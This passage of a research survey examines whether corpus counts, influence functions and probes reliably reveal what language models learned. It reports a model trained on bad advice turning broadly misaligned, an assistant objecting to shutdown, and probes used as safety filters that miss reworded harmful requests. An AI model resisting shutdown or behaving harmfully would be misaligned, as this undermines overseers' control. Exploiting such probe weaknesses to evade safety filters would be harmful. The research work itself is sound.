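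Treating 1,000 co-occurrences as a safe limit for hazardous facts would be a mistake, because a model can give correct answers about pairs that appear together far less often. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples. The low count predicted the relation's missing linear structure reasonably well (its causality score was 44%), but it predicted very poorly whether the model could give the answer.

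A low causality score also does not mean the information is absent from the activations. Storan and colleagues found that several larger models place stars on a sphere that matches the sky, and a single linear function from star to constellation could easily miss that arrangement. The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they do not show what happens to a particular pair that appears 1,000 times. Some relations formed a good linear embedding with fewer co-occurrences.

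The correlation was much weaker, at 0.42, for eight commonsense relations. One links tasks to the people who do them, such as "researching history" to "historian". A text can explain what historians do without using either phrase, so the co-occurrence count misses much of the relevant evidence. Many associations that matter in a bias audit are more like this example than like the link between a country and its capital.

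### Estimating a hidden corpus from a model

If frequent facts have a more linear structure, an outsider might be able to infer the frequencies from the structure. This would help with models whose developers release the weights but not the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict counts from the quality of the linear embeddings, the language model's accuracy, and the probability it gave to the right answer. They fitted it on either OLMo-7B or GPT-J and tested it on the other, treating the second model's corpus as unknown.

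A prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. The table compares the full method with a version that used no information about the linear embeddings, and with always guessing the average count:

| Predicted count | Tested on | Full method | Without linear embeddings | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object alone | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
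| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

Most pairs have similar counts, so guessing the average is right more than half of the time. This makes the method seem to work best for pairs, but on OLMo-7B the full method improved on that guess by only one percentage point, far less than the uncertainty in either figure.

Individual estimates can also be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the method estimated 5,826 when the researchers measured the relation through Prince William and 131 when they used Prince Harry. For the constellation Boötes, the estimate was 346 times too high. An auditor could use the method to roughly estimate how common a name was in an undisclosed corpus. It would be much less useful for checking whether the corpus connects a disease with an ethnic group, or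 a chemical with a weapon, because those questions are about pairs of terms.

### When the counts and the model disagree

*Cross-Care* (Chen et al.) compares disease counts from *The Pile* with the outputs of Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on that corpus, so a mismatch between corpora cannot explain the results. For each disease, it checks whether the counts and the model's scores rank the demographic groups in the same order.

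The paper's results do not support its introduction's claim that differences in the counts align with the models' scores, whatever the size or design of the model. Agreement on the top-ranked racial or ethnic group was "generally poor". White people ranked first in the counts for 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models often ranked Black people first. Indigenous people ranked second to last in the counts for 86 diseases, but the models put Hispanic people in that position for almost every disease. Both rankings put Pacific Islanders last.

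In the gender counts, men ranked first for 59 diseases. Larger models matched the counts less closely than smaller ones, although one might expect a larger model to learn the statistics of its training text more accurately. Agreement was no better for diseases mentioned often in the corpus, so a lack of data is not an obvious explanation. The size of the counting window did not change which group ranked first.

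One possible reason is that neither ranking depends much on the disease. If the same group comes first for nearly every disease, the ranking may mostly reflect how common the group's name is, and "white" is also the name of a colour. PMI would correct for this in the counts. A similar correction for the model would subtract its score for each group in a sentence that names no disease. An auditor could then test whether the remaining differences in the counts match those in the model's scores, which is closer to what the auditor needs to know about bias.

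Chen and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with real US disease rates, which were available in a consistent form for only 15 of the diseases. They used Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was near zero for Pythia and Mamba at every size. Among the other models tested, including Llama and Mistral models, the highest value was 0.33 and the median was −0.05. Pythia and Mamba usually matched the counts better than they matched the real rates, especially for gender. The corpus therefore had some influence on the models' rankings, but not enough for an auditor to use the counts instead of testing the model.

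A simple count also doesn't separate documents that support a claim from those that refute it. *Diagnosing our datasets* examines 12 disputed medical claims and estimates how many documents in each corpus support them. In Dolma, about 46,000 documents support a link between vaccines and autism, compared with about 330 that support magnet therapy for arthritis. But among documents that take a side, only 31% support the vaccine claim, while 66% support magnet therapy. None of the three models with public corpora denied that magnet therapy works. Across the 12 claims, the proportion of supporting documents predicted false answers better than their number did. The sample is small, but it suggests that an evaluator looking for misinformation should count documents that refute a claim as well as those that repeat it.

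The wording of the question mattered too. General-purpose models rejected the false claim in 85% of their answers when asked directly whether there was evidence for it. When the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", they rejected it in only 54%. The training text was the same in both cases, so no count of it could have predicted the difference.

### How the fit changes during training

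The relationship between counts and behaviour can also change as a model learns. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to connect a word with a description of the thing it refers to. They used transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about what is happening, and gave each word one token in the notes and a different token in speech. The model therefore started with "book" in a note and "book" in speech as unrelated as any two words.

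The researchers then tested whether a note about a book helped the model predict the spoken word "book" in a sentence such as "I love this ___". They measured this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word:

gain = surprisal after an unrelated note − surprisal after the matching note

A positive gain means the model has learned the connection. For 100 common nouns, the team compared the gain with the logarithm of the number of 512-token stretches of training text that contained both versions of the word. They reported R², the proportion of the variation in gain across words that the counts explain.

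In Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, R² rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the gain kept growing. Counts were useful for predicting which words the model learned first, but less useful for predicting what it learned later. In an LSTM, an older kind of network, R² kept rising but the gain stayed small. An evaluator who treated a close fit to the counts as a sign of learning would have misjudged both networks.

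The fall in R² does not by itself prove that the model switched to a different method. As the model masters more words, the differences between them may shrink, leaving less variation for the counts to explain. Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the network, where some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carried information from the note to the place where the model predicts the spoken word. Late in training, switching off about seven of these heads raised average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. The counts could not have identified these heads or shown that the LSTM would fail to develop the connection.

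A similar change occurs with factual comparisons. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-2 models questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is about 15 times larger, but France appears about three times as often in the models' training corpus. At each stage of training, they measured how well three things predicted the model's choice: how often it had seen each name so far, the order of the names in the question, and the correct answer.

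After 9 billion tokens of training, frequency was the best predictor for the largest model in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where choosing the more frequent name is usually wrong. Order tended to become the best predictor next, followed by the correct answer if the model learned the task. On country size, the 32-billion-parameter model reached that last stage after about 400 billion tokens, but the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never did. Frequencies that are a good proxy for an early version of a model can therefore be a poor one for the finished version.

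### What a correlation cannot separate

A model may recall frequent facts because they were repeated, because they are easier to learn, or because some other property makes them both frequent and easy to guess. In Chan and colleagues' study, for example, larger countries are mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and frequency. A model that always chose the more familiar country would therefore often be right without knowing the area of either. In small models that the team trained, making the mentions more even weakened the early habit of choosing the more familiar country, which is better evidence that frequency caused it.

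In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to separate cause from correlation without retraining. They studied BERT and similar models, an older type that fills in missing words. They asked whether such a model completes "Barack Obama was born in ___" with the place that appears most often near his name, regardless of what the sentence means.

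To test this, they compared each subject's most frequent partner with its second most frequent. "Safari", the web browser, shares 269 sentences with "Apple" and 256 with "Google". They also included sentences for which the usual partner is unlikely to be right, such as "Safari was sold to ___". Since the most frequent partner usually has a higher count as well, they grouped the pairs by co-occurrence count and made the comparison within each group:

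P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

X is whether a word is the subject's most frequent partner, Y is whether the model predicts that word, and z is the group. do(X) means setting X rather than observing it. Suppose that being the most frequent partner raises the chance that the model predicts the word by 30 percentage points in a group with 40% of the pairs, and by 10 points in the rest. The estimated effect is then 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 points.

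The actual estimate for BERT-base was 18.5 points. For a version of RoBERTa that the team trained on the same text, it was only 5.8, so the same counts can affect one model much more than another. The effect also varied by relation. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, it was about 58 points for manufacturers and for capitals, but close to zero for occupations. An auditor who measured the effect for capitals could not assume a similar effect for occupations.

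These estimates are causal only if the researchers included every common cause that matters, which Elazar and colleagues describe as a strong and untestable assumption. If well-known pairs are easier to learn for a reason that the groups do not capture, the calculation will attribute that effect to co-occurrence. Retraining on text without the co-occurrences avoids this assumption but takes far more compute.

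Nik Khah found a less resource-intensive way to control for how easy a text is to predict. The method compares how well an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model of similar size predict the same sentence. A simple or well-written sentence should be easier for both models to predict, so most of that effect cancels out. The sentence appears a different number of times in each training corpus, so the comparison can test whether the model trained on it more often predicts it better.

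For 747 sentences from the middle of six novels, the effect was in the expected direction but very small. Among sentences from the same book, the rank correlation for the models with about 7 billion parameters was −0.08 (−1 would be a perfect relationship), which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation. Between whole books, the correlation was −0.94, but there were only six books, and Nik Khah attributes this result more to differences in how easily the two families handle each author than to memorisation.

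Signs of memorisation were much stronger for sentences with more than about 1,000 copies, but these were famous lines common in both corpora, so the comparison could no longer separate the effect of repetition from that of fame. The result does not contradict the link between frequency and recall, because predicting a sentence word for word is a different task from recalling a fact, which a model can learn from many different wordings. But the thresholds of 1,000 to 4,000 co-occurrences for linear representations may have a similar problem, because facts that appear that often, such as the largest city of each country, also tend to be the most widely known.

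## Tracing outputs to training documents: text overlap and measured influence

Corpus counts describe a model's training data as a whole, but an investigator often starts with a single answer, such as a piece of dangerous medical advice, and wants to know which training documents led to it. Investigators commonly search the corpus for documents that resemble the answer or state the same fact, and assume that these are its source. This resemblance is an external proxy. Influence functions use the model itself to estimate how much each document contributed to the answer, so researchers can check one method against the other.

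### Searching for similar text

The usual search formula is BM25, which *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) describes as the dominant way of ranking documents by their words. It scores each document d by the words it shares with a query q:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, d) / [f(w, d) + k × (1 − b + b × length of d / average length)]

IDF(w) = ln[1 + (N − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5)]

The sum covers every word w in the query. f(w, d) is the number of times w appears in document d, n(w) is the number of documents that contain w, N is the size of the corpus, and k and b are constants. IDF gives rare words more weight. In a corpus of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7.

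The rest of the formula makes each repetition of a word add less to the score. If k is 1.2 and the document is of average length, one mention adds 45% of the word's weight and ten mentions add 89%. A page that mentions "Warsaw" and "Poland" once each therefore scores slightly higher than a page that mentions only "Warsaw", ten times, if the two words are equally rare. This makes BM25 good at finding pages that connect two things, but, like a simple count, it doesn't distinguish pages that support a claim from pages that reject it.

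Verbatim matching is stricter. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer from an OLMo model with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data, using an extended version of the infini-gram index. It first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. It then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain unusual words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the team's tests, it keeps 23 stretches. It retrieves up to ten documents for each and uses BM25 to rank them by similarity to the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

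The tool is useful for reading a phrase in its original context. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, users could open a matching web page and judge how reliable the page was. But Liu and colleagues warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer, or as evidence that it is true. If a phrase appears in thousands of documents, the tool shows ten of them at random.

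As with exact counts, a missing match is weak evidence, because small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables and other elements had been renamed. For snippets longer than about 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than another tool at ranking the true source first.

### Estimating influence

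The most direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the answers. Doing this for every document in a large corpus is infeasible. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. The method comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over all documents, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document z. Suppose one document receives a small extra weight ε. The best parameters now minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). At a minimum the gradient, which lists how fast the total changes with each parameter, is zero:

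∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply J curves in each direction. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the log probability of the answer, the chain rule gives

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing a document from a corpus of N documents corresponds to ε = −1/N. For example, the mean of 100 numbers can be treated as a model with one parameter, θ, that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)², so H is 1. If the mean is 10 and one of the numbers is 30, the formula predicts that removing the 30 will change the mean by −20/100, or −0.200. The true change is −20/99, or about −0.202.

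In a language model, a document has a large positive influence on an answer if learning the document would push the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. This influence is hard to compute because it depends on the Hessian, H, which would have 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller tables. Even so, the team could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

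*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, a method that could search a whole corpus of 365 million passages. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, applies a simplified correction for H, and scales all gradients to the same length so that long passages don't dominate. The compressed gradients still took up 87 terabytes.

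### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two ways researchers judge these methods. Some tests check whether a method predicts the outputs of retrained models, and others check whether it finds examples already known to support an answer. A method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned a model on sentences from Wikipedia and selected facts it had learned only at that stage. They then measured how highly each tracing method ranked the sentences that stated those facts. Their main score, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so it is 1 if that sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. BM25,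 which doesn't use the model, scored 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the best method that does.

The ranking reversed when the team used invented facts and gave each entity several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". A gradient-based method scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88, so BM25's earlier lead was probably due largely to shared wording. The model may also have partly known some of the real facts before fine-tuning, which would have left little for a gradient-based method to detect.

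Chang and colleagues measured both kinds of success for the same 5,415 facts, using a model with 8 billion parameters. They checked whether the retrieved passages stated the fact, and they also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage to see how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, which searches by similarity of meaning:

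| Text searched | Method | MRR | Facts stated in top ten passages | Rise in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90 |
| Full training corpus | BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Full training corpus | Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
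| Full training corpus | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the prediction. Even Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points. An investigator who assumed that the clearest statement of a fact had the most influence would often have been wrong.

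However, the one-step test favours TrackStar, because a training step moves the parameters roughly along the passage's gradient and TrackStar chooses passages by comparing gradients. The test also measures what the finished model can still learn from a passage. If the model has already learned a fact from a plain statement of it, one more step on that statement may change very little, even if the statement was essential earlier in training.

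Some of the influential passages made sense as indirect evidence. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one passage said he was born in Amsterdam. When the model correctly guessed that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor named Alemayehu, so the model may have associated the name with Ethiopia. Other results were probably noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was a podcast description unrelated to cars.

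Model size also affects which training passages are most influential. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that the influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and as training continued. Grosse and colleagues found that shared wording became less important with size. In one of their examples, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little else in common with it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

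These results are compatible, because a passage can state the same fact or idea in very different words. They suggest that as models get larger, similarity of meaning may become a better guide to influence and word matching a worse one. But the shutdown example is a single case, and the team calculated influence on the pretrained model, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the answer.

### Checks by retraining

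In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested BM25 by changing the training text. They took OLMo 2 models early in training and chose exam-style questions the models had just learned to answer. For each question, they found the 1,000 documents with the highest BM25 scores in the preceding stretch of training text, replaced them with unrelated documents, and trained the model on that stretch again.

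Accuracy on these questions fell by 12.7 to 41.5 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. It never fell below 46%, whereas a simple baseline scored 25% to 28%. Documents chosen by similarity of meaning had a smaller effect in every comparison. Text overlap had therefore found documents that affected accuracy, but not everything the models had learned from. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from earlier training text, which the team left unchanged.

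Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran a similar test of influence functions on 15 grammatical phenomena, using small models trained on Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they set aside sentences that directly contained the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and retrained. For all 15 phenomena, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 reduced accuracy less.

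One influential sentence, "It is not positioned to compete with those products," helped models learn that "this sketch" is correct and "this sketches" is not, although a word search would probably not have selected it. The largest drops were mostly for phenomena the models had barely learned, so some may reflect fragile preferences rather than a loss of solid knowledge. The check required 270 models with 67 million parameters each and would have been impractical for the team at a much larger scale.

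### How far to trust influence estimates

The main criticism of influence functions is that their assumptions don't hold for language models. The formula assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, but many sets can be equally good, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The effect of removing one document is also hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs. And if a corpus contains 1,000 copies of a document, removing one may not change the model's output even though removing all of them would.

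The estimates can also depend heavily on technical choices. TRAK, an earlier method, had an MRR of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues tested it against about 300 wrong sentences per fact, but only 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests, and attributed earlier successes to the cases researchers had chosen.

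Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions are a poor guide to the effects of full retraining. They adopt a narrower interpretation from a 2022 paper by Juhan Bae and others, in which influence functions estimate how the finished model would change if it learned slightly more from a document while its parameters and its outputs on other text stayed close to their current values. This change is well defined even if training stopped early, but the method may miss large changes during training, such as the formation of a new circuit.

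The retraining results of Dai and colleagues provide a more practical defence, because they show that a ranking can identify a group of sentences that matters even if the estimate for each sentence is inaccurate. But rankings are less successful for facts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) took sentences relevant to a set of facts out of Wikipedia, retrained a small model, and looked at 261 facts that it no longer learned. The removed sentences must have mattered for these facts, so a good influence method should rank them highly.

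Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 19% contained both of its names, such as "Paris" and "France", and 66% contained just one. Some of these single-name sentences may have been real evidence, because the team had also removed single-name sentences for less common names. But 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team thinks these ranked highly because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short sentence. So when text overlap and measured influence disagree, the influence estimate may be the wrong one.

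### Tracing a harmful answer

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied influence estimates to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a fifth of the examples removed. Removing the most influential fifth reduced the rate to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth made almost no difference.

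The team compared filtering by influence with filtering by WildGuard, a classifier that judges how harmful a text is without using the fine-tuned model. Removing the examples WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate. But when half of the training examples were good advice, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the rate about as much as filtering by influence. The text alone was therefore enough to identify the harmful half of a mixed dataset, but not which harmful examples mattered most. The most influential examples also differed between models, which a ranking based only on the text could not reflect.

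*Concept Influence* (2026) also found that removing the highest-scoring examples reduced misalignment in every setting it tested. Its method, which draws on interpretability research, outperformed classical influence functions.

Text overlap is still a sensible place to start. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous treatment for burns, and a long, unusual phrase in its answer matches a web page in the training corpus. The investigator can report that the corpus contains the phrase, check whether the page recommends the treatment or warns against it, and search for other copies. To claim that these pages caused the answer, they would need to remove all of them, retrain at least a smaller model, and compare it with one retrained after removing the same amount of random text.

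If the search finds nothing, the advice may still have come from training text that used different words, or the model may have guessed. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 questions that their largest model got wrong according to the answer key. The top passages included one that stated the model's answer for only 28.5% of these questions, and many of those answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais's occupation. More often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer. A false answer may therefore have no single source that an investigator could find and delete. Models can also acquire traits from text that has no visible connection to those traits.

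## Probing: whether the predicted information can be read from the model

Researchers can know which documents taught a model something without knowing what its activations contain. An encoding claim is about those activations, and researchers usually test one by training a probe.

### How a probe tests a proxy

Suppose co-occurrence counts link some diseases to one ethnic group, and an evaluator wants to know whether a model's activations contain the same links. The evaluator trains a probe to recognise that group, using the model's activations on sentences about patients from that group and others. They then apply the probe to patient records that name a disease but no ethnic group. If the counts are a good guide to the activations, the probe's score for the group should be highest for the diseases whose counts are most skewed towards that group.

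A probe can also predict a number. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then predicted latitude and longitude with ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and has the exact solution

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

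A has one row of activations for each place, Y has the true coordinates, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. For example, if a single activation has the values 1 and 2 for two places at latitudes 10 and 20, then W = 50 / (5 + λ). With no penalty, W is 10, which fits both places exactly, and it shrinks to 5 when λ = 5. The penalty matters because the largest Llama 2 model has 8,192 activations per token, enough for a probe without the penalty to fit accidental patterns in the training names.

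Gurnee and Tegmark measured R² on names they had not used to fit the probes. An R² of 0 means a probe does no better than always guessing the average. For Llama-2-70B, R² was 0.91 for the locations of places around the world and 0.84 for the year historical figures died. Nonlinear probes raised R² by less than 0.02, which suggests that the information is available in a linear form.

For places within New York City, R² was only 0.36. The researchers had expected a low figure because most of these places are obscure. They had also excluded places from the world dataset if their Wikipedia pages had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, assuming a model might not know them. Page views are also an external proxy, and the high score for the world dataset applies only to places that passed this filter.

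### Selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control test for probes that may be using the activations only to identify each word. Their main example was labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The check compares the two accuracies:

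selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second learned random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

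Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline check for probes, though the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to describe both the probe and the labels, which penalises memorisation without any tuning for selectivity.

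A more basic limit of selectivity for validating a proxy is that it can't show where the information in the activations came from, only that a probe isn't memorising words. It also adds little when every test item is new to the probe, as in the place-name experiment, because no probe can predict a random label for a name it wasn't trained on.

### A baseline made of word statistics

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained the same kind of probe on static word embeddings, which involve no language model. Barenholtz used Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists of names, divided them into training and test items in the same way, and averaged the vectors of the words in each name:

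| Source of the vectors | R² for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The static embeddings covered at least 85% of the places and 97% of the people. An earlier version of the paper used a separate set of 272 cities, so its results were not directly comparable with those for Llama 2. In that set, static embeddings predicted latitude, longitude and average temperature well, but not elevation, population or GDP per person. The October 2026 version drops this analysis.

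Averaging word vectors is crude because the vector for "Paris" mixes the city with Paris Hilton. Barenholtz therefore also used static vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which record the associations of one place or person. R² rose to 0.79 for places, matching Pythia-2.8B, and to 0.80 for year of death, matching Llama-2-7B. This comparison favours the static vectors in one respect, because a language model has to identify the person or place from its name alone. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which was a source for the lists of names.

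A probe can also reach a high R² when the information in the model is coarse. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a model might represent only which country a place is in. A probe could then give every French town the average latitude of France. Barenholtz calculated that knowing only a place's country or a person's century of death would give an R² of at least 0.96. Within a single country, the correlation between true latitudes and those predicted from Llama-2-7B was only 0.35. Among people who died in the same century, the correlation for year of death was 0.12.

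Researchers can test whether a model contains a real map by leaving out whole regions when they fit the probe. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, the probes for Llama-2-70B did worse but still far better than chance. They tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Barenholtz left out whole continents, and every method failed. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude was 153 degrees for Llama-2-7B and 142 degrees for GloVe. In an ordinary test with random places left out, Llama-2-7B's median error was 8 degrees.

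One of Barenholtz's analyses suggests that Llama-2-7B's activations contain some finer geographic information that can't be linearly predicted from averaged static word vectors. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function could predict from the country, a new probe ordered places within countries better than before, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered the correlation only to 0.46. The remaining information might still come from richer word associations than those vectors can hold. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and larger models may do better on the harder tests.

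The same baseline applies to claims about a model's inner states. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues reported directions for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used a replication set covering twelve emotions. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife can omit the word "desperate" and still contain many words that often appear near it. These results do not address the separate evidence that changing the directions alters Claude's output.

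### What agreement with a proxy adds

Suppose an evaluator predicts from a co-occurrence graph that a model encodes the locations of cities, and a probe then recovers those locations. This supports the prediction, because the information is readable from the activations. It is weak evidence that the model has a map or anything else beyond word associations, because the probe may be reading the same co-occurrence structure that produced the graph. As the calendar example showed, word statistics alone can determine the geometry of an embedding.

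An evaluator could have correctly predicted from static embeddings that location and date would be recoverable from the model. But they would have underestimated the accuracy for places, where R² was 0.50 with GloVe and 0.88 with Llama-2-7B.

To measure what a model adds, it isn't enough to subtract one score from the other. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the case of activations that contain only what the baseline lacks. Suppose a probe on static vectors labels 90% of words correctly. The activations hold information mainly about ambiguous words, and a probe on them alone gets 60%. A probe that receives both gets 98%. Simple subtraction gives −30 points, as if the activations contained nothing new. Conditional probing gives the more useful answer:

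gain = score with baseline and activations together − score with baseline alone

The gain here is 8 points. In RoBERTa, this method showed that part-of-speech information missing from the input layer remained available much deeper in the network than simple subtraction had suggested. Barenholtz ran the comparison in the other direction and found that adding static vectors to Llama-2-7B's activations left R² for places at 0.88, so the activations apparently already contained everything in the static vectors that was useful for this prediction.

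### Probes that learn the dataset

A successful probe can have simple explanations other than static vectors. Some developers have proposed probes as safety filters that detect harmful requests from a model's activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new requests from the same two sets, but only 0% to 43% on harmful requests from two other sets, which means the probes classified most of those requests as harmless.

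The researchers then looked for surface patterns that could explain both results:

- A classifier that used only the words and short phrases in each request, without any language model, had an accuracy of 84% to 100% on the original sets.
- When the team replaced the harmful content of a request with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, the probes still called most requests harmful. Accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%.
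- When the team reworded these innocent requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.
- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate on the original sets. Together, these results make it likely that the probes learned the typical phrasing and vocabulary of the training sets. However, each probe was trained on only one source of harmful requests, so a more varied training set might have produced a better probe.

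The probes' failure also does not show that the models lack information about harm. Three of the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time when asked whether a request was safe, including on the sets where the probes had failed. The information may be in the activations in a form the probes missed, or the models may work it out only when a prompt asks for it.

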